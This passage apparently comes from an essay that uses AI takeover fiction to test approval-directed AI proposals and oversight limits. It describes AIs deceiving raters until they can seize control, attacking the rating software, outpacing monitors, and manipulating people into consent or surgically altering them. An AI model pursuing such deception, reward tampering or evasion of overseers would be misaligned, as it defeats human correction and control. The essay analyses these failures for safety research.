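In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer people a free trial of their services. They follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and nobody trains them on approval. They are excellent workers and drive Underhill, who sells ordinary robots, out of business. They soon run almost everything and forbid whatever might be dangerous, which leaves people with very little to do.

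A scientist called Sledge built the humanoids on another planet after his discoveries led to a terrible war. He didn't trust people not to misuse them, so he made them safe from human interference. He and Underhill try to destroy the machines' distant control centre, but they fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up content, with no memory of having invented them. Underhill sees this and insists that he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation.

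The humanoids take control openly, by doing everyone's job better, and change people's minds only afterwards. They keep their approvers alive because their directive is to guard people, not because they want approval, and they treat unhappiness as one more harm to cure. In the last scene, Underhill deceives the machines by saying he is happy, to stop them from making him happy themselves.

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a story by the pseudonymous Iceman, comes closest to putting approval into the machine's rules. A games studio builds an AI to run an online world based on *My Little Pony*. The AI, which appears as Princess Celestia, aims to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It can do this best for people whose minds it has copied into its world, a process that destroys their bodies. Its creator's rules forbid it to copy or alter anyone's mind without their consent.

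Celestia obeys the rule. It studies each person and finds the argument, offer or moment most likely to make them agree to emigrate. As their friends leave, staying behind becomes less attractive. Celestia doesn't need to force anyone, and faking consent wouldn't work because the rule requires a real decision. Once people have gone from the Earth's surface, it turns the planet into computing hardware and begins spreading through space.

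Those who agreed live on as ponies, many of them among friends that Celestia made for them. They are happy, and they would say so. Celestia wants their consent only as a required step toward satisfying their values, whereas Bostrom's AI wants its sponsor's happiness for its own sake. The consent is also actual approval, since the rule depends on what people decide, not on what they would have decided if a superintelligence hadn't spent years finding the right words.

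### How far "manipulate first, seize later" holds

Alex and the AIs of AI 2027 follow the pattern closely. They mislead people as long as people can stop them, then use force. The threshold formula explains this order. A misleading report takes little effort and the penalty for getting caught is small, while an AI whose coup fails could lose everything. Bostrom's sponsor and Mink's users fit more loosely, because the machines begin by giving people something they really want and don't need to deceive them until the two sides' interests diverge.

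Williamson's humanoids take control first and then operate on the people who object. In *Friendship Is Optimal*, the machine keeps persuading people and never seizes those whose consent it needs, though it takes their planet. A machine that needs willing agreement can't replace persuasion with force, however powerful it becomes.

The pattern would also break if the rating channel were easier to attack than the raters. A weak agent might find a flaw in the software that stores its scores long before it could fool a careful overseer or win a fight. In the Hugging Face attack, agents broke into computers to learn about their scorer without first winning anybody's trust. An AI would probably start with either people or machines, depending on which it found less well defended.

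Even the stories that agree are weak evidence about what real AIs would do. Their writers knew many of the same arguments, and people who share a theory are likely to imagine AIs that behave as it predicts. Cotra says Christiano influenced her views on the subject most, and she also lists Yudkowsky's writings. AI 2027 borrows her idea of playing the training game.

The stories are more useful for checking definitions. A company that checked only whether its overseers were alive and satisfied would see no problem in the cases of Bostrom's sponsor, Mink's caged users and Celestia's ponies, while one that checked only for a break-in at the database would miss Agent-5's years of politics.

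### Whether approval-direction or its limits would have helped

None of these AIs is approval-directed in Christiano's sense. Each chooses actions for the outcomes it expects from them, such as total reward, smiles, delight, human safety or satisfied values. Alex looks closest because people rate its work. But its training adds up the rewards until the end of each long task, so an action that gives it control of later ratings can greatly increase the total.

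Arthur would have no reason to seize the datacentre if Hugh would rate that action 0, even if Arthur could enter high ratings afterwards. This blocks the obvious version of Alex's plan. But as in Christiano's HACK example, Arthur might still make a similar plan if it expects somebody else to control the ratings by the time they arrive.

Each plot also has a proposed limit that fits it better than the others:

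| Story | Limit most likely to block the plot | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | Training each action only on approval given in advance | Work that misleads the rater within one step |
| Bostrom's sponsor | Having the sponsor, as he is now, rate the plan | A plan whose effect on him he doesn't understand |
| Mink | Choosing from the better part of ordinary conversation | Flattery, which is ordinary |
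| AI 2027 | Allowing only steps that people can evaluate | Monitors less capable than the AI they check |
| "With Folded Hands" | Asking people before acting, and obeying if they say stop | People agreeing to one protective rule after another |
| *Friendship Is Optimal* | Having people rate the whole plan before the persuasion starts | Arguments that change their minds as they read the plan |

One-step training is a good defence if Alex wants reward, because the first move in a plan to seize the datacentre would earn no credit for the top marks that followed. It is a weaker defence if Alex has other motives, because Alex could pursue them whenever two actions had equal approval. In Cotra's story, Magma also has a strong reason not to use one-step training, because the company wants an AI that finds plans its engineers would never have thought of.

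A quantilizer based on ordinary conversation would never choose Mink's cages, because nothing people do in helpline calls or friendly chats resembles caging and breeding users. It could still flatter users much more often than most people do, so it would prevent the story's ending but leave its beginning largely the same.

The committee in AI 2027 has something like the help Christiano proposed for Hugh. Weaker AIs read Agent-4's research, understand some of it and flag some of its lies. But in amplification, the assisted overseer is supposed to be at least as capable as the model it trains, and these monitors have fallen behind Agent-4. A rule against any step that people and their trusted helpers can't understand would have stopped Agent-4 from designing its successor. It would also have stopped much of the research that gave OpenBrain its lead, and the committee voted to continue largely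 because a competitor was two months behind.

It would have helped Underhill a great deal if the humanoids had asked him first, because he would have given a low rating to a plan to forbid everything dangerous and operate on anyone who objected. Their directive requires them to obey unless obedience might lead to harm, and their maker deliberately made them impossible to correct. That directive is the kind of fixed, slightly wrong goal that Christiano wanted to avoid.

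Celestia does ask, but only after months or years of carefully chosen conversations. If Hugh had read in January that it would befriend him, wait until his friends had gone and then offer him a place beside them, he might well have refused. By December he sincerely agrees. A rule based on his judgement in January would protect him from being manipulated into agreeing, but it would also overrule him if he had simply changed his mind.
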